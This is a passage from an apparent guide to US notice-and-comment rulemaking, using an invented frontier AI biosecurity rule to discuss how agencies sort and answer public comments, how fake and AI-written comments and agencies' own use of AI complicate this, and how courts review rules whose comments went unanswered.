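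Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% also cited their own work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. A laboratory reporting its own experiment has to cite itself, but an agency that relies on a few organisations that cite themselves may see only their side of a technical dispute.

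Tran and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the idea that firms achieve information capture through public comments alone. That conclusion goes somewhat further than their method allows. Information capture depends partly on volume, and holding length constant removes much of that effect. They also excluded supplementary attachments, where a firm might put its technical reports. In addition, a firm can submit important data of its own without citing anyone.

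The sample has other limits. Many of the dockets were requests for information, so the results may not apply to comments on binding rules. One of the paper's regression tables lists only 26 dockets for the same 2,664 comments, so the sample may cover fewer consultations than the headline figure. Most of the short comments the researchers excluded came from individuals. Some may have contained a useful finding, although they averaged only 184 words in the group whose average length the paper reports.

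A citation count does not measure quality or influence. A comment with 50 citations may not address the rule's text, and the strong comment on clause 4(a) might cite only the researcher's own test. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators acted on them, but they cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

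## Sort the comments and write the response

When the comment period on the example rule closes, the agency may have the laboratory's results, a developer's 200-page submission and thousands of copies of one letter. Officials then have to write a preamble that answers every significant point in them.

### From 10,000 comments to a list of issues

Suppose the example rule drew 10,000 comments, and 5,500 of them were copies of form letters that advocacy groups had written. Staff would start with these letters, keeping one copy of each, recording how many people sent it, and reading anything senders had added, because a biologist who signs a form letter may add a paragraph about a relevant experiment.

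Staff would then sort the other 4,500 comments by issue. A developer's brief that objects to the threshold, the pass mark and the starting date would go under three headings. The laboratory's results and those of the researcher who wrote 1,000 questions would go under the same heading, because both suggest that the threshold misses dangerous models. Some agencies hire contractors for this work, according to *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023).

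Next, officials would decide which issues are significant. If they are unsure whether an issue is significant, they should usually respond to it, because writing a paragraph in the preamble takes much less work than defending a lawsuit.

For each significant issue, officials then have to decide whether to change the rule and write down why. They should write the explanation while they are making the decision. Nachmany, in *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond*, quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling as saying that "the writing is the thinking". If an official cannot write a convincing paragraph in defence of the 10^26 threshold, that is a reason to reconsider it.

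Finally, someone who did not draft the preamble should compare it with the list of issues. That person should also reread the strongest comments in full, because staff may have left a point off the list while sorting. Only one of the 90 commenters on the Treasury's easement rule noticed the problem with later improvements to the land.

### Three answers for the example rule

The agency's published answers might look like this. All of the comments and test results are invented.

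| Comment | Decision | Answer in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| A civil society group notes that clause 4(a) does not mention fine-tuning. A developer could stop its main training run just below 10^26 operations and continue training afterwards. | Accepted | "We agree. The clause now counts all operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning." |
| The laboratory and a researcher report that two models trained with 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations gave as much dangerous help as larger models. They propose a threshold of 10^25. | Rejected | "We repeated both tests and obtained similar scores. We then tested 20 other models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and all 20 scored below our 50% limit. The two models in the comments had trained on specialised biology data, and the 20 had not. The proposed threshold would add about 200 models a year to the test, nearly all of them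 harmless." |
| A novelist asks the agency to make developers pay for the books they use in training. | Out of scope | "This rule concerns biological misuse. Our statute gives us no power over copyright." |

The agency can accept a comment in two sentences because most of its response is in the revised rule. It needs more space to reject the threshold comment because it agrees with the evidence and must explain why it is keeping the rule anyway.

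Even so, the rejection doesn't address a narrower option. If biology data made the two smaller models dangerous, the agency could test only the small models trained on such data and leave the other 200 alone. The person doing the final check should notice this. The agency could add that requirement, possibly after another round of comments, or explain that it cannot define "specialised biology data" precisely enough to enforce it.

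A lazy agency might have written only that it had considered the comments and believed the threshold was appropriate. New York's financial regulator has published some answers like this and some much better ones.

### How New York's financial regulator answered

The New York Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, adopted a cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms in 2017. In late 2016, it had answered more than 150 comments on the proposed rule in the six-page *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*.

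The department accepted several requests. It cut the time that firms must keep certain records from six years to five. It clarified that a firm could give the role of chief information security officer to someone who also had other duties. It also deleted a passage that might have implied that firms had to audit all their suppliers' computer systems.

The department partly accepted complaints about the deadline for reporting attacks. Commenters said that 72 hours was too short because a firm spends the first few days working out what happened, and that the department would receive many useless reports. The department kept the deadline, which it considered essential to protect the markets, but limited the duty to events that a firm must report to another official body and events reasonably likely to do material harm to the firm's normal operations.

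Other answers were thin. Some commenters thought the definition of "information system" was too broad. The department replied that it believed the scope was "appropriate in the context of the revised proposed regulation", and it said almost the same about the definition of "publicly available information". These replies did not show what the department thought was wrong with the objections. The department also did not name any commenters or count how many had raised each point.

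The department did better when it amended the rule in 2023. According to NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), the department took comments on an informal draft in July 2022, on the formal proposal that November, and on a revised proposal in June 2023, receiving more than 1,200 in all. More than 600 of these came in the November round, which the department answered in the 92-page assessment, with nearly four times as much space per comment as in 2016.

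In some of its responses, the department gave reasons that a critic could test. In extracts that NYU published, one commenter wanted the rule to cover only the parts of a firm's business that the department regulates. The department replied that an attacker who entered through an unrelated system might reach protected data if the firm had not isolated its systems properly. Another commenter wanted firms to report only breaches that affected New York residents. The department answered that a breach of any customer's information suggests a security weakness, wherever the customer lives.

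The department published further answers with the final rule. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023) notes that in many cases the department saw no reason to change its text, but it did clarify that when an attack hits a supplier, the 72 hours begin once the regulated firm itself determines that it has to report. The department also let firms certify "material" compliance, so that a trivial lapse would not prevent a firm from signing.

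AI developers will probably make similar complaints if the New York office proposes rules on incident reports, since the RAISE Act also has a 72-hour deadline. The office cannot extend a deadline that the legislature set. But it could reply, as the department did to the financial firms, that a first report may contain limited information and the firm can add to it later.

### Mass comments

Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who answered public comments, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that federal rules rarely attract 100,000 comments. They identify two recent exceptions, a White House budget office proposal on federal grants and a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count as residents. They also point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

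The published totals have not been reliable either. The comment form on Regulations.gov used to ask anyone who attached a file from several people how many people it represented, and the site added any figure up to 999,999 to the docket's total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters wrote that the grants proposal had received 500,000 comments, but the true number was a little over 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4, 2026.

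### Fake comments

The best-known case of fake comments involved net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites or charge companies more for faster service. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021).

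Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake* attributes about 8.5 million fake comments to a campaign by the broadband industry, which wanted the net neutrality rules repealed. A 19-year-old college student submitted another 7.7 million opposing the repeal. The industry had paid marketing firms to collect comments from real people, but some of the firms submitted comments in the names of people who had not agreed to them. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the New York attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

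The FCC repealed the rules and said it had not relied on comments without substance. That position is legally sensible, because a million comments that only express support for a repeal give the agency nothing to answer, whether they are real or fake. But fake comments still waste the time of staff, who must search through them for the few comments that contain evidence.

The number of comments may matter more when elected politicians make the decision. In June 2025 the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator, which includes elected officials, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The regulator had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation,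 traced them to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant had hired it to organise the opposition.

Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* describes an emailed comment that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several messages came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages.

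The three denials show that some of the names were false, but five replies are too few to estimate how many. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, so the case is weaker evidence about machine-written comments than the headlines suggested. It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

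### Machine-written comments

In frontier AI rulemaking, fabricated evidence is a greater danger than fabricated opinion. The agency can set aside 20,000 comments that only state opinions, but it must consider a relevant experiment, and anyone can now use an AI model to write a convincing comment that reports false scores for a small model. The agency should therefore ask the commenter for the scoring code and access to the questions, and repeat the test if it can. If the commenter refuses, the agency can say so in the preamble and give the results less weight.

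Honest commenters can use the same tools. A university laboratory that cannot afford a lawyer could ask an AI model to turn its results into a comment that the agency has to answer. An agency that ignored the comment because a machine drafted it would take a risk, since whether a comment is significant does not depend on who wrote it.

California's legislature has tried to separate people who use AI from machines that comment on their own. Its SB 1159 excludes AI systems and automated agents from the definition of a "person" for purposes of public engagement with government. A California Assembly analysis describes the bill as a tool against fraudulent participation, while noting that AI can help people with disabilities draft comments. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that no member of either house voted against the bill in the final votes, and that it went to the governor on August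 28, 2026. A rule like this would help only if officials could tell which comments came from people, and the Los Angeles regulator could not do that even by writing to the people named in the comments.

### Agencies that use AI on comments

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published the recommendation *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. It encouraged agencies to use software that finds duplicates and said they could post one representative copy of a mass comment. It also advised them to let people report comments that someone else had filed in their names. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for Public Citizen, quotes other advice in which the Conference suggested that agencies might "prioritize transparency" about their AI systems so that outsiders can review them.

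Some agencies have looked at using AI for more than finding duplicates. The EPA has announced that it will use AI to sort and categorise comments under human supervision, and the White House budget office has explored using AI to group comments by topic. The Transportation Department plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Skerry quotes its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." The plan covers writing rules, not answering comments, but a department that wants drafts in minutes may be tempted to answer comments as quickly.

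The most extreme plan came in 2025 from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation. DOGE wanted to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and claimed that AI could save 93% of the labour. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and 0.01 seconds for each comment. At that rate, an official would get through all 164,000 comments on the grants proposal in about 27 minutes. DOGE has since disbanded, and the expected mass repeals had not happened by the autumn of 2025.

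### The legal risk of an AI summary

Agency heads rarely read every comment, and courts let them rely on their staff. But the D.C. Circuit warned in *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984) that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis, who work for the legal advocacy group Governing for Impact, think an agency could breach this duty by approving an AI model's analysis of the comments without independently checking it.

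The skew in some summaries would be easy to miss. An AI summary might accurately state that "several commenters preferred a lower threshold" but leave out the laboratory's test results. An official who read only the summary would think the laboratory had offered just an opinion. Corcoran, who favours using AI to process comments, warns that grouping them may lead agencies to give less thought to individual comments and minority positions.

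Checking a sample does not remove the danger, because an agency can lose in court for not answering one significant comment, as the Treasury did in the Eleventh Circuit. Suppose an AI model sorted the 4,500 comments that were not form letters and marked 4,000 of them as containing no significant point. Staff then read a random 100 of the 4,000 and agreed with the model every time. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, so the model might have missed nearly 120 comments that raised a significant point.

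For most rules, staff could read all the comments themselves. At two minutes each, one person could read all 4,500 in about 150 hours, or a little under four weeks. The AI model could then check the draft preamble against the comments for points that staff had missed. Even if it made a mistake, staff would already have read every comment.

Ascher and Lewis also argue that an agency must justify its use of an AI model much as it must already justify its use of a mathematical model. It would have to explain how it chose and instructed the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions that agencies took with AI, according to SEJ's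 *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### Can an agency respond through a machine?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes the most ambitious case for using AI on comments. He argues that agencies already neglect most comments because they concentrate on sophisticated parties that might sue. An AI model could group every comment by issue and map the objections for the agency to answer. The agency would count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence, and would publish the weight it gave to each kind of comment. A university laboratory with no lawyers might do better under this system.

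Nachmany is more cautious. He thinks agencies can defend using AI to sort and summarise mass comments, but he objects to letting it write the responses. He imagines the EPA giving a model a proposed rule and all the comments on it, and telling it to defend the rule against the best objections. An official skims the text for obvious errors and publishes it. The record would contain an answer to each important point, yet nobody at the agency would have read the comments. Nachmany acknowledges the best defence of this process, that the official adopted the text by approving it, but he answers with Dooling's point that agencies often make their decisions while drafting, well before anyone signs.

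Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, thinks this kind of process could look better from outside than the present one, because the agency could give longer and more individual answers. A written response used to be reasonable evidence that someone had thought about a comment, since writing one took effort, but AI has removed most of that effort. Aida also worries about instructions that settle the outcome in advance. An employee told to reject every criticism may come to doubt the rule while writing, whereas an AI model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" may just comply.

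Skerry goes furthest and opposes agencies using AI at any stage of rulemaking. Her memo compares AI to predictive text on a smartphone, which badly understates what current models can do. Her stronger argument is that careful checking can use up the time AI saves. That is a good reason to keep AI away from the final judgment on the laboratory's evidence, but not to make staff find 5,500 copies of a form letter by hand.

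Two problems Ascher and Lewis mention, invented facts and trouble with long documents, should shrink as AI improves. Nachmany's objection would remain even if the model's answers were perfect, because it concerns whether officials considered the comments. Even so, a court might find it hard to strike down a rule if the AI-written answer was correct and the record supported it. An agency would be in much more trouble if it had told the model what to conclude and that came out in court.

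So the most useful safeguard is to publish the instructions, and people on both sides of the argument support similar disclosures. Aida wants agencies to disclose that they used AI and perhaps which models and prompts. Caputo wants the public record to include a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, test results and any version changes.

A frontier AI regulator will probably sort its comments with a model made by a company it regulates. If a developer's model had summarised the laboratory's attack on the threshold, outsiders would have reason to doubt the summary even if it was fair. The agency could give the same comments to models from two competing developers, have staff read every comment the models disagreed on, and publish both sets of results in the docket.

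## How courts review a rule when comments went unanswered

If an agency publishes a final rule without properly answering an important comment, usually nothing happens unless someone sues. The court first checks whether that person has a right to sue. It then reads the agency's record, decides whether the agency explained itself, and chooses a remedy.

### Who has the right to sue

Federal courts hear cases only from people with standing. A challenger must have suffered a concrete injury, or be about to suffer one, that the agency caused and that a ruling would probably fix. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that a party the government regulates usually passes this test easily, but that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone who objects to how the government regulates someone else.

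A developer covered by the example rule could sue because it would have to pay for the biological test and might have to delay a release. The university laboratory probably could not, because the rule costs it nothing and its complaint is that the threshold lets other people's dangerous models go untested. Having its comment ignored is not enough of an injury on its own. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups complained that they had lost the chance to comment on small timber projects, and the Supreme Court held that losing a procedural right does not give anyone standing to sue unless the loss affects a concrete interest.

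A safety group would face a similar problem, because it would have to show that exempting smaller models put its own members at substantially greater risk of a biological attack. Everyone shares that risk, and it depends on what an unknown attacker does. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to seek stricter conditions on the drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the Court found their predicted injuries too speculative. It also rejected the argument that an advocacy group gains standing by spending money to oppose a policy.

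Unregulated parties can sometimes sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state could sue over federal inaction on greenhouse gases because rising seas threatened its coast. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers could challenge rules that applied only to carmakers because a drop in petrol car sales would predictably cost the producers money. A safety group might therefore look for an ally with money at stake, such as a company that sells biological testing. That company would still have to show that the statute aimed to protect its interest.

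### What the judges read

Most challengers have six years to sue over a federal rule, but some statutes set much shorter deadlines, such as 60 days under the Clean Air Act. Judges read the record that the agency had when it issued the rule, including the comments, and do not hold a new trial on the science.

The agency must then defend the rule on the reasons it gave when it issued the rule. If the agency's lawyers answer the laboratory's results only after the developer sues, the judges would normally disregard that answer, however good it is.

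### *Ohio v. EPA*: a plan built for 23 states

The most important recent decision on unanswered comments is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Under the Clean Air Act, when the EPA tightens an air-quality standard, each state writes a plan to meet it. The plan must also stop the state's pollution from contributing significantly to a neighbouring state's failure to meet the standard. If a state's plan falls short, the EPA writes a federal one.

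The EPA lowered its ozone limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015. In 2022 it said it intended to reject more than 20 state plans, most of which proposed no new cuts in emissions. While it was still taking comments on those rejections, it proposed a single federal plan for 23 states.

The federal plan limited nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, from power plants and factories. The EPA listed ways to cut these emissions and estimated what each would cost per ton. For example, power plants could fully run equipment they already had for about $1,600 a ton. The agency then looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which extra spending would do little more for air quality in the states downwind. Every state in the plan had to adopt the measures up to that point.

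Several commenters thought the EPA's rejections of the state plans were unlawful. The Air Stewardship Coalition added that if the agency ended up treating those plans differently, it "would be required to conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution". The Supreme Court dispute was largely about what that sentence meant.

By the time the EPA published the final plan in June 2023, courts had already suspended its rejections of four state plans. The agency had added a severability clause, which kept the plan in force for the remaining states if any dropped out. More suspensions followed, and eventually the EPA could not apply its plan to 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 produced more than 70% of the emissions it had meant to address. Ohio and others still covered by the plan asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend it while they challenged it. When that court refused, they went to the Supreme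 Court.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for five justices, granted the suspension. He reasoned that the EPA had chosen its measures assuming all 23 states would take part. Because states differ in their industries and existing controls, losing half of them might change the point beyond which more spending would cut little more pollution, and the EPA had never explained why it would not. The severability clause showed that the agency knew states might leave, but Gorsuch wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". He thought the comments had given the EPA fair notice, even though they did not word the objection as the lawyers later did.

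After the justices heard the case, the EPA published a detailed explanation that its limits did not depend on the number of states. Gorsuch would not consider it, because the Clean Air Act lets judges consider only the record that existed when the agency issued the rule.

Justice Barrett dissented, joined by the three liberal justices. She quoted the Coalition's sentence in full and read it as a complaint that the EPA had proposed a federal plan too early, before it had finished deciding on the state plans. The EPA had answered that it had to start early to meet a legal deadline. In her view, nobody had said with reasonable specificity, as the Act requires, that losing states would change the cost calculations. The agency's response to comments ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

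Barrett also thought the EPA would have issued the same plan even if it had given the missing explanation. The EPA appeared to have calculated costs from nationwide data for each industry, so a power plant in Ohio would face the same limit whether or not Texas was in the plan. The Clean Air Act lets judges overturn a rule for a procedural error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would otherwise have been significantly different.

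Gorsuch replied that the government had not made these arguments itself. Its lawyer also could not say for certain that the analysis would give the same result for a single state.

Barrett reads the comment more accurately, since it mentions neither costs nor the knee in the curve. But the EPA could have avoided the dispute by putting its 2024 explanation in the 2023 rule. An agency regulating AI should assume that opposing lawyers will later give every vague comment its strongest reading, and should respond to that reading.

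### *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*: asking for data and ignoring it

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, made a plainer mistake. Companies sometimes buy back their own shares, perhaps because they believe the shares are underpriced or because executives want to raise earnings per share to collect a bonus. In May 2023 the SEC ordered companies to disclose their reasons for buybacks and to report daily buyback figures every quarter.

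When it proposed the rule, the SEC said it could not quantify many of the economic effects and encouraged commenters to send data that would help. The Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Com of the USA v. SEC* (2023) describes three ways to measure them that the US Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups suggested. The SEC could use academic databases on executive pay to see whether buybacks rose when bonuses depended on earnings per share. It could repeat a British study of how many companies had used buybacks to trigger bonuses. Or it could look at how investors reacted in countries that required more frequent disclosure.

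The SEC admitted it had never considered any of these suggestions. Its lawyers first discussed the suggestions' merits at oral argument, which the court held was too late. The judges agreed with the SEC that the law did not generally require it to quantify a rule's effects. But the SEC had defended its lack of numbers by saying they were unobtainable, and the three suggestions contradicted that.

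The judges also faulted the SEC for not showing that improperly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem. The SEC lost the rule because of these two faults, although the judges rejected a separate claim that the rule violated companies' freedom of speech.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Judges give agencies much more room when the science is unsettled and the agency admits it. The nuclear fuel-cycle rule from *Vermont Yankee* returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. No permanent repository existed, so nobody could test the assumption.

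The justices upheld the rule without dissent. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainties and concluded that they were too small to affect the decision on any individual reactor. It had also used deliberately pessimistic figures for other parts of the fuel cycle. Justice O'Connor wrote that courts should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

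The Supreme Court took a similar approach to poor data in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The FCC had relaxed its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcasters in one market, predicting that the change was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. It acknowledged gaps in its data and had repeatedly asked for better data but received none. An advocacy group, Free Press, had submitted two studies suggesting that earlier relaxations had reduced minority ownership, which the FCC considered but interpreted differently. The Court unanimously upheld the change, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act imposes no general duty on agencies to carry out their own studies.

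In the buyback case, the Fifth Circuit rejected the SEC's reliance on *Prometheus* because the SEC had not examined the data it requested and received. The FCC's request in *Prometheus* had produced no useful data.

This difference matters for frontier AI because tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons are new and often small, and a threshold set this year has to cover models that developers will train next year. If judges insisted on firm proof, an agency could hardly regulate such models before something went wrong. Under *Baltimore Gas* and *Prometheus*, it can act on a reasoned prediction. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it did not remove their deference to agencies on facts and policy.

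### A challenge to the example rule

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sues to overturn the example rule. It argues that the laboratory's results contradict the agency's case for the 10^26 threshold, and that the agency therefore had no good reason to burden the developer while exempting a smaller rival whose model is just as dangerous.

The developer wants no rule at all, but it can probably use the laboratory's comment asking for a lower threshold, because courts usually require only that someone raised the issue with the agency, not necessarily the person suing. In *Ohio*, Barrett noted that the majority relied on some comments that the challengers had first cited in their reply briefs or that the Court had found itself.

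The developer's chances would depend on what the agency had written about the laboratory's results:

| Answer in the preamble | Likely result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The developer wins | The SEC never considered the three suggestions |
| "We are aware that some smaller models may pose risks, and we believe the threshold is appropriate." | The developer probably wins | The EPA knew that states might drop out but gave no explanation |
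| "The laboratory tested one small model. We asked developers for results on others and received none. We will start with the largest models and review the threshold in a year." | The agency probably wins | The FCC had asked for better data and explained its prediction |
| "We tested 20 other small models, and all of them passed." | The agency very probably wins | No close match; the agency did more than *Prometheus* requires |

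The third answer would take the agency a few sentences and no experiments, but it has to be true. If a second laboratory had submitted results on five more small models and the agency had overlooked them, its position would be close to the SEC's.

The agency could also argue that any gap in its reasoning was harmless, as Barrett argued in the EPA case. Section 706 requires judges to consider whether an error was prejudicial but, unlike the Clean Air Act, doesn't require a substantial likelihood that the rule would have been different without the error. The argument would be hard to win if the unanswered comment concerned the agency's reason for the threshold.

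### What a court can order

A court's fastest remedy is a stay, which suspends a rule while the case continues. Judges ask whether the challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and what the public interest favours. In *Ohio*, both sides had strong arguments about harm, because the plan would have cleaned the air in downwind states, while the challengers faced large costs they could not recover later. The decision therefore depended on who was likely to win.

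A challenger with plenty of time to comply will find a stay harder to get. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a rule on carbon emissions from power plants and offered to hear the case quickly instead. The first deadline for state plans was May 2026, and a state that missed it would only receive a federal plan that it could later replace. If the example rule gave developers 18 months to prepare, a developer would struggle to show that it needed immediate relief.

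A stay is temporary in theory, but it can remain in place after the agency loses interest in the rule. After the change of administration in 2025, the EPA told the D.C. Circuit that it was reconsidering the ozone plan and intended to finish any new rule by the autumn of 2026. The court paused the case, *State of Utah v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The plan remained suspended without a final ruling on whether it was lawful.

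Groups defending the ozone plan objected that people would breathe dirtier air in the meantime. Judge Rao, in a statement that Judge Walker joined, replied that courts generally do not weigh hardship to parties who support the regulation of others, since they "merely benefit" from it. So if the agency asked for a delay, a court might give little weight to a safety group's worries about untested models, even if the group had joined the case to defend the example rule.

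When a challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, a court order cancelling the rule. Judges sometimes use remand without vacatur instead, sending the rule back to the agency but leaving it in force while the agency repairs it. To choose between them, the D.C. Circuit usually weighs how serious the fault is and how likely the agency is to fix it against the disruption that cancelling the rule would cause. Judge Rao called remand without vacatur exceptional and noted that several judges and scholars think courts have no power to use it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court left open whether courts may vacate a rule for everyone or only for the people who sued.

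According to Cooley's *Fifth Circuit pulls the plug on SEC's final share repurchase rule* (2023), the court first left the SEC's buyback rule in place and gave the agency 30 days to correct it, because it saw a "serious possibility" that the SEC could justify its decision. The SEC did not do so in time. On December 19, 2023, the Fifth Circuit (2023) cancelled the rule, which it found "no less flawed" than it had been in October.

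The choice of remedy would matter even more for the example rule. If a court cancelled the rule because the agency had not answered the laboratory's comment, which asked for more testing, developers could release even their largest models without the biological test. A court could avoid this by leaving the rule in force and setting a deadline for the agency to answer. Thirty days might be enough for the agency to explain tests it had already done, but probably not to run new ones on 20 models.

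### Repealing a rule

An agency must also answer significant comments when it proposes to repeal a rule. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that the Administrative Procedure Act treats adopting a policy and undoing it the same way. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. But if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, it must explain its decision in more detail than if it were adopting a policy for the first time.

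In 2001, the Forest Service included the Tongass National Forest in Alaska in a national ban on most new roads, because the forest otherwise risked losing important features of its roadless areas. In 2003, under a new president, the Service exempted the forest, finding without any new facts that existing protections were enough. In *Organized Village of Kake v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected the exemption by six votes to five because the Service had not explained why it now saw the same facts differently.

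An agency that repealed the example rule would face the same question. If it had originally found that the two largest models it tested gave dangerous help with biology, it could not simply announce that large models were safe. A commenter could resubmit the original test results, and the agency would have to explain what was wrong with them or why the cost of testing now outweighed the danger.

Reliable figures on how often agencies lose because of unanswered comments are hard to find, since published counts usually combine this fault with others. The best-known count, by the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, found that agencies in the first Trump administration lost more than three-quarters of the challenges to their policies, many of which were repeals or delays. But the count includes agencies that exceeded their legal powers or skipped notice and comment altogether,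 and people tend to sue over the weakest decisions. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely an agency regulating AI is to lose over one neglected comment.

Courts are still reviewing the second Trump administration's repeals. Law360's *Petitions Challenging EPA MATS Rule Repeal Consolidated In D.C. Appeals Court* (2026) reported in April that the D.C. Circuit had combined two challenges to the repeal of parts of a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal* reported that the judges in a case about delayed deadlines for cutting methane seemed unsure at oral argument that the EPA had acted properly.

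### The greenhouse-gas endangerment finding

The largest of these disputes concerns the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. On February 12, 2026, the EPA finalised a rule that repealed both the finding and all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

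When the EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it argued partly that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. It drew on a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Energy Department. Environmental groups sued over the panel, and in January 2026 a federal court declared that the panel had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. E&E News (2025) had already reported that former EPA officials expected the agency to drop the report because relying on it was legally risky.

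The EPA's final rule no longer rested on the scientific argument, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over pollutants without direct local or regional effects, and also that regulating American vehicles would be futile because their emissions were too small to matter.

This switch weakened the position of everyone who had sent in climate research, because the EPA could treat much of it as irrelevant to a purely legal reason. A future agency could do the same with the example rule. If it decided that its statute had never authorised biological testing, it could tell the laboratory in one sentence that its results were irrelevant. But a court might reject that reading of the statute, because after *Loper Bright* judges decide for themselves what a statute means.

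The futility argument is easier to attack because it depends on calculations. In April, two groups of challengers, one of 24 state attorneys general, petitioned the EPA to reconsider the rule. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they complained that the EPA had relied on technical analyses it carried out after the comment period closed, which the public had no chance to criticise. Hopkins (2026) identifies a broader argument under *Fox*, that the EPA cannot discard a finding based on extensive science without a comparably rigorous justification.

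The repeal took effect on April 20, Chemnick (2026) reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. By then, public health and environmental groups, 18 young people, and a coalition of states, cities and counties had asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn it. So had the Zero Emission Transportation Association, a trade group whose members have a commercial stake in electric vehicles. In June, environmental and health groups also sued over the procedure the EPA had followed, Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*.

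The main case has moved slowly. Some challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the repeal, and in July some also asked it to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could act on the reconsideration petitions. The EPA opposed both requests. As of August 11, 2026, the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) listed no ruling on either.

The petitions were necessary because the Clean Air Act requires people to take an objection to the EPA first if nobody could have raised it during the comment period. Barrett thought the challengers in *Ohio* should also have petitioned the EPA first. The Administrative Procedure Act has no such requirement, so someone objecting to late, undisclosed evidence behind a repeal of the example rule could normally go straight to court. They would still need standing, and the developers freed from the biological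 test would have no reason to sue.

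## Raise new evidence after a rule is final, or where there is no rule

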